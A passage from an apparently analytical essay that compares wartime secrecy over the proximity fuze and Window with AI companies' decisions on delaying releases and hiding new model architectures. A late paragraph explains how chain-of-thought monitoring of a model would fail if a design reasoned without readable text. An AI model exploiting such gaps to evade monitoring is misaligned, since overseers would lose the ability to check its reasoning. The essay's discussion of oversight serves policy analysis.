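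These figures come from a model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland's group wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. Still, it is plausible that two weeks without a new model's help in research would matter more than six weeks without starting the next training run, because the wait applies to every new model and directly interrupts the use of AI to improve AI. The Allies never faced this problem, because a proximity fuze could not help anyone design a better one.

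### Competitors, customers and everyone else

A German copy of the fuze would have killed Allied airmen. A rival's copy of an AI model takes sales from the original developer, but it may benefit the public by lowering prices or giving more people a tool for finding flaws. It may also do harm if the rival leaves out the safeguards. In wartime the government and the public mostly wanted the same secrets kept, whereas a company may want to prevent copying that the public would welcome.

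National rivalry makes the wartime comparison stronger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and gives this as one reason not to stop development altogether. On that view, a Chinese copy of an American model is a strategic loss as well as a commercial one.

AI companies also want competitors to copy some of what they do. Amodei calls this a race to the top, in which one company adopts a safety practice and others follow to attract the same staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting method but objects to the larger strategy, because a company that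 races to build advanced AI to set an example also makes others race. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

Commercial rivals can also negotiate, whereas neither Germany nor Britain could have proposed an agreement on foil without revealing what it knew. American AI developers could agree on common limits, although Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

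Wartime commanders were inclined to hold Window back too long because the losses from waiting were harder to trace to a decision than the losses from retaliation would have been. A company that sells AI probably has the opposite bias, toward releasing too early, because it loses revenue when it withholds a model and can see that loss in its accounts. The harm from release may be an attack on a stranger's computers that nobody ever traces to the model.

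GPT-2 and GPT-5.6 fit this pattern loosely. OpenAI held back its largest GPT-2 for nearly nine months, when it had no product to sell. In 2026, with a large business, it accepted a thirteen-day restriction on GPT-5.6. According to The Information, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. GPT-6.1 Astra does not fit, because OpenAI gave up a launch that was only weeks away.

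Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after it announced its training delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because the company had been listed for less than two weeks and was rumoured to have made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Traders may have bought the shares because the delay made the next model sound powerful.

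The people who might be harmed by an AI release take no part in the decision. Morrison represented civilians in the argument over Window, but a hospital hit by an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have dealt with the company whose model the attackers used. A government could represent such people, and the request over GPT-5.6 may have been an attempt to do so, but outsiders cannot judge a decision when the only public explanation is "security". Amodei wants the government to have the power to block releases, under a defined procedure that would prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions.

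### Would the discoverer of a new architecture keep quiet?

An AI model's architecture is the arrangement of calculations that turns its input into its output. Nearly all of today's language models are based on an architecture called the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. OpenAI, which became a competitor to Google, used the published architecture to build its main product, the GPT models.

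A company that discovered an equally important architecture today would probably keep it secret. Britain had to choose between using foil and hiding it, but the company could do both by selling access to a hosted model and publishing nothing about how the model worked. Rivals could use the outputs to imitate the model's answers, but would learn much less about its architecture.

How long the secret lasted would depend on how much of it one person could pass on. An employee changing jobs could explain a simple idea, like cutting foil to half a wavelength, to a competitor in an afternoon. But if the discovery worked only after months of adjustment, like the tubes in the fuze, the competitor would need much of the team.

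Even without leaks, independent discovery would limit how long a secret lasts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each rival has a 5 per cent chance of finding the same architecture in any month. With one rival, the secret would last 20 months on average. With four rivals working independently, the chance that at least one finds it rises to about 18.5 per cent a month, and the average falls to between five and six months. A secret is therefore worth less when there are more rivals. The calculation understates the problem, because rivals who read the same papers and hire from the same universities are likely to be exploring the same ideas.

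AI companies and their researchers also have reasons to disclose discoveries. Researchers want credit, and some may prefer to work where they can publish. A company looking for investment has reason to publicize its progress. Even a company that said nothing would reveal something by selling a model that was suddenly much better or cheaper, as OpenAI did with o1. To hide the discovery completely, it would have to use the model only internally and give up the sales. That would be hard for a company with large bills, unless it expected the model's help with research to be worth more than the revenue.

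### Would silence give safety work more time?

Publishing a powerful architecture would let every developer use it, including those with the weakest safeguards. If the discoverer kept it secret, fewer companies would build such systems, and the discoverer could study them before others built their own. Amodei argued in September 2026 that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent that time on alignment.

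A longer lead also makes it easier to slow down. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay that long would use up half of a three-month lead. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that Anthropic felt able to slow down partly because American companies had made distillation harder and Chinese developers were falling behind. If so, secrecy had already allowed some time for safety work, but this is one reader's interpretation, and Amodei does not give it as a reason.

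But a lead gives safety work more time only if the company uses it for safety. The RAF largely wasted the year it had to prepare Window, and a company with a secret architecture would be under pressure to use its lead to get further ahead. Anthropic has at least reassigned people as well as changing dates. Nolan reports that it has transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others.

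Outsiders would find it hard to tell which way a company was using the time. Another commenter on the same post, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be moving its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Jacob Young replied that someone inside would probably expose such a public deception. That offers some protection when a company has announced a pause, but if it has announced nothing, employees have no broken promise to report.

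Keeping a new architecture secret can also slow safety work. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. The same argument counts against hiding a new architecture, since outside researchers couldn't study the system they most needed to study. The US Navy made this mistake in 1942 when it stopped the foil tests near Boston.

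A new architecture could also make existing safeguards useless. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra partly by reading its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. This method would fail if a new design reasoned without producing readable text. The discoverer's staff would know, but governments and independent researchers might still assume that someone could read the most advanced models' reasoning.

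The discoverer could avoid some of this by keeping the design from competitors while telling evaluators everything and telling the public which safeguards no longer worked. Cherwell allowed something similar when he let the tests of foil against British radar continue in secret. A statement that a model's reasoning was no longer readable would give rivals a hint about where to look. That seems acceptable, since such a hint is far less useful than a design, and other developers would need the warning if they were likely to find the same architecture.

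The value of secrecy also depends on how much time safety work needs. If it needs a year or two, as Amodei estimates, a secret that added six months to a developer's lead would help substantially. Lifland and his colleagues think it needs many years, far longer than the American lead over China, which Amodei says is rarely more than six to twelve months. If they are right, no company could keep a secret long enough, and an international agreement would have to provide the time. A hidden architecture would make such an agreement harder to reach, because governments would be trying to limit a technology that one side had not admitted to having.
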